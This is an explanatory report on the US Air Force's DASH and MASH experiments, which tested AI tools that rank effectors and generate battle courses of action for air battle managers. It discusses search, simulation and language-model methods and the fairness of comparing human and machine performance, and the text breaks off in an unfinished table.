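# Air Force Experiments with AI-Generated Courses of Action for Battle Managers

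## Air battle managers, courses of action and the experiments in Las Vegas

In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which programmers built artificial intelligence (AI) tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. The Air Force named the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers worked through simulated combat with their usual equipment, then similar combat with the new tools, and assessors compared the two. The Air Force had run a one-week trial in September 2024, before the series, and it ran two more two-week experiments in May and July 2026.

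Nearly everything public about this work comes from the Air Force. Henley (2025) described the first experiment in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* and wrote most of the later official accounts. She works in public affairs for the 505th Command and Control Wing, the parent unit of the laboratory that hosted the events. The trade press adds a little. A reporter watched part of the second experiment for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and two of the officers in charge gave interviews for SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*.

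### The battle manager's job

An air battle manager is an officer or enlisted specialist who works from a radar aircraft or a ground station. Requests for action, called taskings, arrive on a screen, and the battle manager must find forces that can carry out each one. The choice depends on dozens of variables, including the type of target, the available friendly forces, the weather and the risk to civilians. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part in the second experiment, told DefenseScoop that the work is hard because so many taskings come in at once.

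Suppose a tasking arrives to destroy an enemy radar, and a bomber is within reach. The bomber can fly a long route over the sea, which requires a tanker to refuel it, or a short route over land, which requires another aircraft to first suppress a missile battery along the way. On either route, an intelligence aircraft has to check whether the radar has moved, and the bomber needs a data link to receive any new position. The nearest tanker is due to meet a flight of fighters in 20 minutes. While the battle manager is working out whether the fighters can wait, two more taskings appear.

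The scene is invented, but participants described similar work. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager in the second experiment, said that a complicated tasking usually requires more than one bomb on one aircraft. It may require different weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, and finding the whole combination is slow.

The right answer may also lie outside the Air Force. The Air Force calls anything that can produce a desired effect an effector, whether it is a missile, a jammer or a cyber capability. The simulations in the second experiment included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.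 He added that he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems. He needs a tool that suggests options he would not have thought of, since speed alone would not help him much there.

In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the group that leads the experiments, pointed out that Air Force battle managers have no authority to use the space or cyber effects they plan with. In those cases they act as staff officers, gathering information and presenting a set of options to the general who has the authority.

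### What a course of action contains

A course of action (COA) is a proposed sequence of actions, with the forces, timing and support it needs, to meet a commander's aim. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), a notice to industry, gives the most exact account of how a COA is developed. The process starts with matching an effect to the means of producing it. In the scene above, the effect is the loss of the enemy radar, the effector is the bomber, and the "deliverable" is the weapon it drops.

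The planner then decides which other effects the main one depends on, such as refuelling, suppression of the missile battery and a fresh fix on the target. Next, the planner builds what the laboratory calls a web of events, which covers everything that must happen for the bomber to succeed and for every participant to end up somewhere sensible afterwards. A plan that destroys the radar but leaves the tanker stranded is incomplete. The web can hold several paths to the same end, in this case the sea route and the land route. Finally, the planner describes each path by its usefulness to the mission, its cost and its risks of doing worse or better than expected.

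Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives a wider range of examples. A course of action may set out a long-range kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it), a way of managing jamming and radio frequencies, a response to a space or cyber problem, or the movement of aircraft to other bases. Ohlund said the tools in the third experiment took into account factors such as risk, fuel, time limits, routes, and how forces are grouped. He said commanders would carry out only some of the options that software generates, and the rest would stay open as the situation changed.

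All this makes a course of action much harder to check than a single recommendation. One wrong assumption about fuel or timing can make an otherwise sound plan fail.

### Human-machine teams and decision advantage

A human-machine team is a group of people and software working together on the same decision. Battle managers already use a lot of software, but it mostly presents information and leaves people to develop the options, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In the experiments, software generated options too. When Air Force statements refer to humans alone, they therefore mean people using their usual software. Henley explained that battle managers in the first experiment's comparison runs had their existing tools and training, but not the new tools.

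Decision advantage is the ability to make better and faster decisions than an opponent, a definition the laboratory credits to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon's campaign plan for joint command and control uses nearly the same words but adds "consistently", according to a contract notice reproduced in G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026). Both definitions are relative to the opponent, so a crew that doubles its speed gains no advantage if the opponent triples theirs.

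Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of every US service, and of allies, so that data can pass quickly between them. The Department of the Air Force (DAF), which comprises the Air Force and the Space Force, contributes the DAF Battle Network. DefenseScoop's *How the Air Force is experimenting with AI-enabled tech for battle management* describes this network as a system of systems. The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) is the department's effort to modernise battle management, and its Cross-Functional Team writes operational requirements for the network's architecture, digital infrastructure and software. The DASH experiments help that team decide what to ask for. The tools that companies bring to Las Vegas are prototypes, and the companies keep the rights to them.

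### Who ran the experiments

The ABMS Cross-Functional Team led the series and wrote the Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into separate decisions. Each experiment's task came from this model. Col. Christopher Cannon led the team during the 2024 sprint and the first DASH. By the second DASH, Ohlund had succeeded him. Many of the published figures come from these two officers.

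The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis (ShOC-N) hosted the experiments off base, at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, which made it easier for companies and allied personnel to take part. ShOC-N is also called the 805th Combat Training Squadron and is based at Nellis Air Force Base. SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor* identifies it as the Air Force's battle laboratory. Its staff wrote the combat scenarios, ran the simulation, instructed the operators and entered their own software team alongside the companies.

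The Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate invited the companies to the 2024 sprint, and for the third DASH its staff and the Cross-Functional Team chose the companies that seemed to understand the problem best, Ohlund told SIGNAL Media. For the 2026 events, the laboratory also built an "orchestrator", government-owned software through which rival companies' tools exchange data. By the July event, which the laboratory and the Cross-Functional Team led jointly, the laboratory's software was also showing operators and developers live measurements from each trial, Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

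The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the same laboratory, did much of the measuring. During the second DASH, it collected data on the operators' performance, their workload and how they worked with the software, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

The Air Force designed the task, wrote the scenario, entered a team and measured the outcome, and it has announced no outside evaluator. It also asked DefenseScoop not to name the six companies in the second experiment, which prevents outsiders from linking results to products. This is not unusual for early military research, where the aim is to learn what to buy, but it means the published figures have had little scrutiny from anyone without a stake in the programme.

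### The events

Each of the first four events focused on one decision. "Perceive actionable entity" means working out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable towards something in the battlespace. "Match effectors" means ranking the available ways to produce a chosen effect. "Generate battle courses of action" means building the full plan around that match. The May 2026 experiment combined all three decisions in one workflow, and the Air Force renamed it the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH.

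| Event | Date | Decision tested | Software teams | Nations present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint week | 9–13 September 2024 | Generate battle courses of action | 9 (8 industry, 1 military) | United States; no ally named |
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | 5 (4 industry, 1 military) | United States, Canada |
| DASH 2 | Late July to about 1 August 2025 | Match effectors | 7 (6 industry, 1 military) | United States; no ally named |
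| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | 7 (6 industry, 1 military) | United States, Canada, United Kingdom |
| MASH | May 2026 | All three of the above, linked | 7 (6 industry, 1 military) | United States; four unnamed allies observed |
| DASH, reported in September 2026 | July 2026 | Posture and sustain assets (as planned) | Not published; budget for about 6 companies | United States; no ally named |

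The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* supplies the details of the 2024 sprint. Published dates for the later events sometimes conflict. SIGNAL Media placed DASH 2 in September 2025 and DASH 3 in December, but official photographs show both taking place earlier. The Department of War published pictures of DASH 2 from 29 July, and a picture of DASH 3 in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (2025) dates from 24 September. ExecutiveGov gave Monday 21 July as the planned start of DASH 2, and two working weeks from then end on 1 August.

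The Air Force planned MASH for 4 to 15 May 2026, according to the solicitation in SamSearch's *CALL 01 MASH* (2026), and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* includes an official photograph from 13 May. MASH was the first event in the series in which Space Force members worked as operators.

The most recent experiment took place in July 2026, and Henley (2026) reported it on 8 September. It was planned for 13 to 23 July, and a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows a briefing on the 23rd. The experiment's subject is less certain. The solicitation that G2Xchange summarised asked companies for tools to "posture and sustain assets", with tasks such as finding gaps, weighing trade-offs and assessing an enemy's counter-moves. The photograph's caption instead describes tools that recommend actions against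 targets and generate courses of action, which sounds more like MASH. The table follows the solicitation because companies submitted proposals for that work.

In 2025 and early 2026, officers spoke of holding three or four events during 2026. By the end of November, the Air Force had published accounts of two. DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) covered ShOC-N's Capstone 2025, held at Nellis Air Force Base in November 2025. That event also tested AI for battle management but was not part of the DASH series.

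### Two questions about the results

Air Force officials present these experiments as steps towards decision advantage. How well the experiments support that claim depends on which decisions the software took over, how fair the comparison with unaided people was and how the assessors measured speed and error. It also depends on whether a gain over one's own colleagues in a simulation is evidence of a gain over an enemy.

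The other question is which decisions people still make. After the 2024 sprint, Cannon welcomed that some teams had produced software that "made the decision for the human", as quoted by the 505th Command and Control Wing. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded ShOC-N during the 2025 series, later told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision. Both statements can be true if the software makes the smaller choices that go into a plan and a person approves the result. But a person who didn't make those choices may have little basis for rejecting the plan.

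## Dividing battle management into decisions that software can make

The Air Force needed a list of a battle manager's choices before it could give some of them to software. The Transformational Model for Decision Advantage provides that list. It divides command and control into 52 decisions and describes the choice a person makes in each one and the information needed to make it. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the decisions fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13 of them.

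The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), a notice to industry, describes the model as a set of functional models in SysML, a diagram language for engineers who design complex systems. The model resembles a very detailed job description, which companies use to write programs that do parts of the job. It is not itself an AI, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* described it as one.

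### Why Col. Jonathan Zall built it

Zall, who later became the ABMS capability integration chief, started work on the model in early 2022. That January, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had told the ABMS team to find specific, measurable improvements to command and control. Brig. Gen. Daniel Clayton, who led the team before Cannon, recalled the order in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024). The team soon found that the services disagreed on what command and control meant in practice.

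Analysts had watched headquarters in the Pacific and Europe at work and could describe what people did there, but could not tell whether it was good, Zall told FedScoop in *Air Force develops new model for battle management*. A description of current practice, which Zall called the "as is", gives buyers no standard for the system they want next, the "to be". Zall's answer was a model of the "must do", the decisions that battle management requires regardless of equipment or headquarters. He hoped the model would still hold for officers serving in 2032 and beyond.

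His superior at the time, Brig. Gen. Jeff Valenzia, worried about companies' products. Officials told FedScoop that companies had demonstrated sophisticated tools based on flawed or outdated ideas of battle management, which could lead commanders to make bad decisions faster. Valenzia called the existing functions a "black box" because the services had placed them in various organisations without knowing how they interacted.

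The 2024 notice requires the model to define battle management precisely enough for everyone to share the definition, sort systems by the decisions they help with, and provide measures for comparing how well different systems perform in a common scenario. These measures make experiments possible by letting assessors compare tools that different companies build for the same decision, with the same inputs and expected outputs.

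Clayton said that crews might face tens of thousands of planning and battle management decisions in the first 12 hours of a Pacific war, but that all of them would fit into 25 bins, 13 for battle management and 12 for planning. Each bin was an opportunity to build a microservice, a small program that does one job and plugs into a larger system.

Officials have publicly named some of the 13 bins. FedScoop listed parsing orders and plans, facilitating coordination and improving situational understanding. AFCEA's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort* added searching a domain and applying priorities. It also reported a plan to first test the model at Nellis in December 2022, starting with matching effects to the means of producing them. The team measured people's unaided performance on that decision in the summer of 2023 and in December added software, which Clayton said improved on the baseline.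 So the Air Force had worked on "match effectors" for well over two years before the second DASH.

### Three decisions and a drifting ship

The 2025 experiments tested three of the 13 decisions, and each decision's output feeds the next. The table is based on Henley's account of MASH and adds details from the earlier events.

| Decision | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | Reports about things in the battlespace, orders, rules of engagement, time available | Effects worth producing |
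| Match effectors | The list of effects | For each effect, a ranked list of capabilities, or sets of capabilities, that could produce it |
| Generate battle courses of action | The ranked pairs of effect and effector | For each pair, a plan that adds the support needed from start to finish |

One DASH 3 scenario required operators to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The case below is based on that scenario, but its details and numbers are invented.

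A supply ship has lost its engines off an enemy coast. In two hours the current will carry it into view of a coastal radar that guides anti-ship missiles. A tug is coming to pull the ship clear, but it won't finish until 90 minutes after that. The rules of engagement permit jamming but forbid attacks on the coast unless the enemy fires first. The commander wants to save the ship and the crew.

"Perceive actionable entity" starts with everything in the area that someone might act on: the ship, the radar, the missile battery and some fishing boats. Destroying the radar is possible, but the rules don't permit it. Evacuating the crew is possible and permissible, but less desirable than saving both the crew and the ship. Jamming the radar is possible, permissible and desirable. The output is a short list of effects, with "the radar cannot track the ship between minutes 120 and 210" at the top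 and "the crew is off the ship" as a fallback.

"Match effectors" finds ways to achieve the top effect on the list. Suppose eight aircraft, some crewed and some uncrewed, carry suitable jammers. The software ranks them by how well they could jam this radar, then ranks the options for each of the other effects.

"Generate battle courses of action" takes the best match and plans the rest of the operation around it. The jamming aircraft needs a route, a start time and perhaps a tanker. Another aircraft has to check whether the radar is jammed and report the result over a data link. When the plan is complete, the software repeats the process for the next aircraft on the list.

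Accounts of the first decision differ. Henley's definition for DASH 1 covers rescue and resupply as well as attack, and an Air Force official told Breaking Defense that an entity could be friendly, enemy, neutral or unidentified, or even a relationship or an event. DefenseScoop described the same decision as determining whether an object should become a target. After MASH, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools identified and categorised entities. The difference matters in this case because what most needs attention is a friendly ship, which a tool that looked only for targets would miss.

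### How options multiply and how limits remove them

If each of the eight aircraft could fly any of four routes, use any of three refuelling plans and start at any of five times, there would be 8 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 480 combinations for a single effect. Choosing among six surveillance aircraft and three data links as well would raise the total to 480 × 6 × 3 = 8,640, of which a person under time pressure will look at only a handful.

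Most of the combinations cannot work, however. The refuelling plans in this example are to refuel before the jamming, after it, or not at all. The possible start times are now and 20, 40, 60 or 80 minutes from now. The flight takes 65 to 80 minutes, including any refuelling on the way.

| Limit applied | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| Rules of engagement: one route crosses neutral airspace, and another is safe only after a forbidden strike on the battery | 240 |
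| Range: three of the eight jammers cannot reach the radar from outside missile range | 150 |
| Timing: starts at 60 and 80 minutes bring the jammer there too late | 90 |
| Fuel: four of the five remaining aircraft cannot do without a tanker | 66 |
| Tanker: it is busy for the first 30 minutes, so an aircraft that leaves now cannot refuel on the way out | 56 |

The limits have removed 424 of the 480 combinations, or 88%. None of the checks is difficult, but the job is slow for people because they have to apply every check to every combination, then do it again when the tanker's schedule changes.

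The list of 56 is only as good as the limits used to produce it. If the software has no data showing that the tanker is busy, ten unworkable plans stay on the list and look exactly like the others. After DASH 2, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the ABMS team, described an error of this kind to The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). In his example, the software proposes a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. The aircraft, weapon and target in such a plan may all be real, and the match may be correct on a clear day.

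### Searching through structured data

The most direct way to produce a list of courses of action is to search for them. The developer puts the facts into tables, with a row for each aircraft and columns for its position, speed, fuel and weapons, and writes each limit as a rule that software can test. The program then builds combinations, discards those that break a rule and scores the rest.

With 480 combinations, the program can try them all. With millions, it can't, so it usually starts by testing the choices that can rule out the most combinations. Rejecting the route through neutral airspace first eliminates 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 combinations before the program checks any tankers. A related method, branch and bound, keeps the best plan found so far and abandons any partial plan that could not beat it even if the remaining choices turned out as well as possible.

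Scoring requires a formula. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted each path described by its usefulness, cost and risk, and a simple score combines them:

score = usefulness − (*a* × cost) − (*b* × risk)

The weights *a* and *b* express how much the commander cares about cost and risk. For example, suppose that among the 56 plans, Plan A has a usefulness of 90, a cost of 40 and a risk of 20, while Plan B has a usefulness of 75, a cost of 10 and a risk of 15. If both weights are 0.5, A scores 60 and B scores 62.5, so B ranks first. If the commander cares half as much about cost, *a* falls to 0.25 and A ranks first, 70 to 65, even though nothing about the aircraft or the enemy has changed. A battle manager who sees only the ranking cannot tell how much it depends on the weights rather than the facts.

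When a search program produces a bad plan, the cause is usually an outdated table, a missing rule or weights that don't match what the commander wants, rather than an arithmetic error. If a rule is missing, a plan can satisfy every listed limit and still look wrong to an expert, like the one that used the infrared weapon under cloud. Bad weights are harder to spot, though one sign is that the top ten plans are nearly identical. Solving each tasking separately can also cause conflicts, because two good plans may depend on the same tanker at the same moment, and nobody will notice that by reading either plan alone.

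Some older planning aids use rules written by experts. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, value these systems because a user can follow the reasoning and compare it with doctrine, the military's written guidance on how to fight. A user can do the same with a well-documented search program, and if a plan is missing, a developer can find the rule that removed it.

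### Playing plans out in a simulation

A plan can score well and still be fragile. If a plan has five independent steps that each work 95% of the time, the whole plan works only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). In practice the steps aren't independent, because a late tanker delays the jammer and everything that follows. Simulations account for this by running the plan many times, with delays, breakdowns and enemy reactions drawn at random.

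If the supply ship stays hidden in 80 of 100 runs, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Running all 56 plans 100 times takes 5,600 runs, which is feasible in a crisis if each run takes milliseconds but not if each takes a minute. Developers therefore often search first and simulate only the best few plans.

Extra runs narrow the margin of error, but they don't correct a wrong assumption that every run shares. If the simulated radar crew never changes frequency, all 5,600 runs will overstate the jamming's effectiveness. Park and colleagues similarly note that plans based on wrong forecasts of the enemy's plans are likely to fail. To find the fault, an analyst can change one assumption about the enemy and run the simulation again. If a plan's success rate drops from 80% to 30%, the plan depended on the enemy behaving as first assumed.

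Simulation can also train software. In reinforcement learning, a program plays thousands of simulated fights and adjusts itself towards choices that led to good results. It can then propose a plan almost at once, without a new search. But it may also learn quirks of the simulator, such as a gap in radar coverage that exists only in the code. Park and colleagues also note that commanders must be able to justify a decision, and that models that go straight from raw data to an answer give them little basis for doing so.

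### Language models that read orders and draft plans

Orders reach a headquarters as prose, and someone has to turn them into rules before a search can begin. Language models can read the prose directly. COA-GPT, which Goecks and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to use a language model for the whole process, from reading the mission to producing courses of action. A commander entered the mission as text or an image, and the system returned courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). The developers supplied military doctrine by putting it in the model's input, a method called in-context learning, instead of retraining the model.

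Military doctrine runs to many volumes, more than a language model can take in at once. Retrieval is a common solution, and Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a version for the Brazilian Air Force. Their software cuts manuals into overlapping passages and stores a numerical representation of each. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 passages closest in meaning, has a second model compare each with the question, and passes at most five to the language model, which writes an answer with references. Everything runs on a laptop without an internet connection, so secret documents stay on that laptop.

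In a pilot with ten multiple-choice questions on electronic targets, the system scored eight, matching the human result. It took 7.1 minutes, while four trained analysts with the manual at hand averaged 26.5. The test covered knowledge of doctrine, not planning, and the analysts did not use the system. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the score is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Still, the design is useful for planners because it lets them trace an answer back to a page.

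When a language model drafts a plan, its typical mistake is a fluent sentence with a wrong fact in it. The draft may send a tanker that isn't on the list, or give a jammer twice its real range. A program can catch many such mistakes by comparing every name and number in the draft with the tables. Omissions are harder to catch. If the retrieval step misses the page about neutral airspace, the plan may never mention that airspace, even though all its references are correct. A simple test is to request the same plan in different words. If the recommended route changes with the phrasing, the model was not working from the facts alone.

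### Combining the methods

Each method makes up for some of the others' weaknesses, so a sensible design uses each for what it does well. For the drifting ship, a language model could turn the orders into rules, a search could produce the 56 workable plans, a simulation could test the best ten, and the language model could explain the results in plain English.

Park and colleagues, who work at South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, propose an architecture of this type. Language models would interpret the operation plan, together with maps, images and other intelligence. Other parts of the system would develop courses of action and test them in wargames suited to the size of the unit before one is chosen. Their paper describes a design and reports no trial of a finished system. They also observe that public evaluations of fully automated course-of-action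 planning are scarce because of secrecy, so outsiders have little to compare the Las Vegas tools with.

Combining methods creates a new source of error where one method passes its output to the next. Suppose the language model reads "no attacks on the coast unless the enemy fires first" and records only "no attacks on the coast". The search and the simulation will then correctly apply the wrong rule, and no plan on the list will include shooting back if the enemy fires. Comparing the plans with each other won't reveal the error, because they all share it. Someone has to compare the recorded rules with the original order.

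### What is known of the tools in Las Vegas

Nobody outside the programme can say which of these methods the DASH tools used. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the ABMS team taught the companies about the model and told them what outputs it expected, but let them decide how their tools would produce those outputs. For DASH 1, the Air Force did not prescribe a format or a screen layout either. The companies are anonymous, so the only clues are in officials' remarks.

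Some of those remarks concern agents, programs that start tasks without waiting for a prompt. An unnamed industry participant in DASH 1 praised the experiment as a way to make "agentic AI" useful in operations. Breaking Defense wrote that the Transformational Model itself uses agents, which is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's notice, where the model is a set of diagrams. No official has described an agent at work, though a company may well have built one.

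DASH 3 probably included language models. Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but told Henley that his team remained watchful, particularly with language models that may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms. He did not say how many of the seven teams used language models, or for what.

Other comments suggest more ordinary programming. Ohlund said that a single algorithm fix would have greatly improved one company's results in DASH 2, which sounds like a rule or formula that a developer could identify. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude said the tools made subtle errors because developers had not had time to include some factors in two weeks. The developer of a search program has to list such factors one by one. Claude may have been speaking loosely, though, and language models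 also fail when their input lacks a fact.

The best evidence concerns the most successful tool in DASH 3. People and software both received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating particular targets. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the winning company had put all the data into a common form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages, but did not say whether staff or a language model did the translating. This looks like preparation for a combined system, in which prose becomes structured data before planning starts. It also means part of the tool's success came from work done before timing began.

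DASH 2 also had problems with data. Capt. Steven Mohan told DefenseScoop that tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. One company said the government would get better solutions if it released data samples with its request for proposals. The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which Senior Airman Besner Carranza described as helpful. But a written reason doesn't show how a tool produced its ranking, since a search program can fill in a template and a language model can write a plausible explanation after the fact.

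### Is battle management an art?

Many officers would object that a good battle manager reads a situation as a whole, and that cutting the job into 13 pieces loses what makes the person good at it. Zall answered this objection in an interview with Brown, in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*. He accepted that war has no mathematical solution, but complained that calling battle management an art ends a conversation to which science could contribute. He argued that the model helps to separate the tasks that suit machines from those that need a person, especially where they involve moral judgement.

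Brig. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for buying the Air Force's command and control systems, said at the Mitchell Institute event that modern war no longer behaves like a machine in which a known input gives a known output. He argued that engineers must therefore "thin slice" the problem until each person faces one decision that a human mind can manage and software handles the rest.

That works well if the slices are nearly independent, and Clayton described the model's larger areas as discrete and orthogonal. The drifting ship suggests that decisions within battle management are less independent. Suppose the tug had not yet set out. A tool that judged actions one at a time would reject a tow, since the tug could not reach the ship before the radar detected it. It would also reject jamming, because the ship would still be drifting when the jamming stopped. The two actions together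 would save the ship, but later decisions in the chain could not combine them if the first decision had already ruled out both.

The Air Force's design deals with part of this problem. The tool that generates courses of action works down a ranked list of matches, so a second-best jammer with a good refuelling plan can still beat the best jammer with a poor one. Options that never reached the list are still lost, and recovering them would require sending information back up the chain so that earlier decisions can be made again. The decisions are also not always kept separate in conversation. Claude described DASH 2's output as courses of action, although the official task was to match effectors.

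"Desirable" is the hardest term in the model to turn into code. Range and fuel determine what is possible, and the rules of engagement determine most of what is permissible. Whether to risk an aircrew to save a damaged ship depends on how much the commander values each, and two competent commanders might disagree. Software can use the weights in the scoring formula to show what follows from either view, but someone has to choose those weights.

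The Air Force has since moved towards problems of this sort. After the July 2026 experiment, Ohlund told Henley that the work had focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He said it gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The scenario also changed the rules of engagement partway through. When the enemy reacts, a jammer's value depends on the enemy's next move, so a ranking that ignores that move may be wrong by the time anyone uses it.

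In 2025 Zall told DefenseScoop he wasn't sure the model had completely transformed the Air Force's modernisation of command and control, though he thought the experiments had shown that modern computing could feasibly help with battle management. He called the model a theory, and said his team were not professional scientists but were trying to use the scientific method. Henley went further in an account of MASH and declared the model validated. The experiments show that companies can build working tools from the model's descriptions in a week or two. Showing that Zall divided the job well would require testing his 13 decisions against a different way of dividing it, and the Air Force has published no such test.

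## Setting up a fair comparison between people and machines

Once a company has built a tool for one of Zall's decisions, someone has to test whether a crew does better with it than without it. If the test compares times, the result depends on which run comes first, how well each side knows the problem, and whether the clock stops when the software finishes or when the crew does.

### The September 2024 sprint

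The Air Force first tried this in its one-week sprint of September 2024. The nine teams had three days to refine their software with battle managers present, and operators were to use the tools on set problems during the last two days. The Air Force Research Laboratory hypothesized in advance that changing the software would change both average performance on the task and its variability, compared with a baseline.

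The laboratory chose four criteria: speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. It asked how fast the human-machine team could decide, how free of errors its decisions were and how confident the operator was in the result. Cannon told the 505th Command and Control Wing that completeness meant the software should account for every asset from start to finish and should not ignore good options that are "physically possible and tactically sound".

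Completeness is the hardest of the four to score. A scorer can mark an option as missing only if somebody already knows it exists, so an expert first has to list the good options. If that list is too short, a tool gets no credit for producing a good new option, and may lose marks because the answer looks strange.

At the end of the week, Cannon said the results "certainly exceeded human ability" but that his team did not yet have good enough data to draw final conclusions. The official account includes no figures.

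### From the first look to the final run

The Air Force Research Laboratory kept the four criteria for the 2025 series. For DASH 1, it also wanted to count the decision opportunities the team recognised and those it missed. Its *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to that event, gives the planned timetable.

| Dates in 2025 | Planned activity |
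|---|---|
| 31 March | Classes, then a first scenario run |
| 1–4 April | Software development |
| 7 April | Optional checkpoint with another scenario run |
| 7–8 April | More software development |
| 8–10 April | Final scenario runs with the software |

Each company could send at most four people and had about six working days of the two weeks to write code. They spent most of the remaining time watching crews and testing.

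Developers first watched a crew make the decision without their tools, then built a tool and tested it with battle managers. In DASH 2, these tests were 45-minute simulations called "vulnerabilities", or VULs, and developers often sat next to the operators and heard their criticism during the runs. DefenseScoop reported that some developers also did the simulation themselves, with airmen instructing them, to understand the problem better. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz of ShOC-N described the scenario as a generic one in which one side's aircraft cross into the other's territory, bomb or shoot down their targets, and leave.

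In the final comparison in DASH 1, according to Henley, battle managers first worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar but not identical one with the new software. The assessors compared their speed and accuracy. Breaking Defense described a single mixed staff of Americans and Canadians working through both scenarios.

This contact between developers and operators makes sense for a programme meant to produce useful software quickly, but it also makes the comparison easier for the software. After watching one scenario and adjusting its code for a week, a team faces a similar scenario, so the result shows how the tool performs on problems like those it was built for. Operators who have spent days advising a developer may also want the tool to succeed.

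### How practice can look like a benefit

Testing the same crews twice largely cancels out the differences between them, because a quick crew is quick in both runs. Changing the scenario stops people from repeating answers they remember, but they usually still do better the second time they attempt a kind of task.

Suppose a crew works without a tool in two runs, and takes 16 minutes to solve a typical problem in the first but 12 in the second because it has learned the screens and the missile ranges. If the assessors had given the crew a useless tool between the runs, they would have credited the tool with saving 25% of the time.

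The usual remedy is to alternate the order, so that half the crews use the tool in their first run and half in their second. In the next example, also invented, practice still saves four minutes and the tool itself saves six.

| Crews | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool in second run | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Tool in first run | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Average of both groups | 14 | 8 | 6 |

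Averaging across both groups gives a fair comparison because practice has helped the unaided runs exactly as often as the aided ones. Either group alone would give the wrong answer. With a useless tool, both averages would be 14 minutes. The order of the scenarios should also be balanced, since one of two "similar but not identical" scenarios may be easier. Half the crews in each group should start with scenario A and half with scenario B.

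If the same crews alternate between working with and without the software, a battle manager who has seen it suggest a satellite may think of satellites in a later unaided run. This would make the software look less useful than it is. Using separate crews for each condition avoids the problem, but the Air Force would need more crews.

The DASH timetable also makes it awkward to alternate aided and unaided runs, because there is no tool to use on the first day. The Air Force has not said whether the first day's run in DASH 1 was also the baseline. If it was, the crews had about a week to learn before the final runs. Similarly, in a statement that DefenseScoop published, Capt. Adam Sochia compared what his team at MASH could do unaided "a week ago" with what it later did using a tool. The organisers could let developers watch a first run, leave its timings out of the results, and then alternate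 aided and unaided runs during the last three days.

It isn't clear whether every event tested the same people both with and without the tools. The War Zone described DASH 2 as a contest between human-only teams and human-machine teams, which suggests separate groups. But Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that his crew did a baseline run and also worked with the tools.

Practice probably does not explain the largest claims. To match the seven-fold gain in speed reported for DASH 1, the crew in the example would have to cut its time from 16 minutes to a little over two, and few people improve that much in a week. Practice matters more for Cannon's other claim, that the software's errors were "on par with human error". If the people made those errors on their first attempt at an unfamiliar exercise, a practised crew might have made fewer errors than the software.

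### People alone, software alone, and people with software

Assessors can compare the work of an unaided crew, the baseline, with the software's raw output or with the work of a crew using the software. The series name and the laboratory's questions about speed and accuracy both refer to human-machine teams, but most of the published figures describe the software by itself.

| Event | Software alone, compared with people alone | People with software, compared with people alone |
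|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | No figures | No figures |
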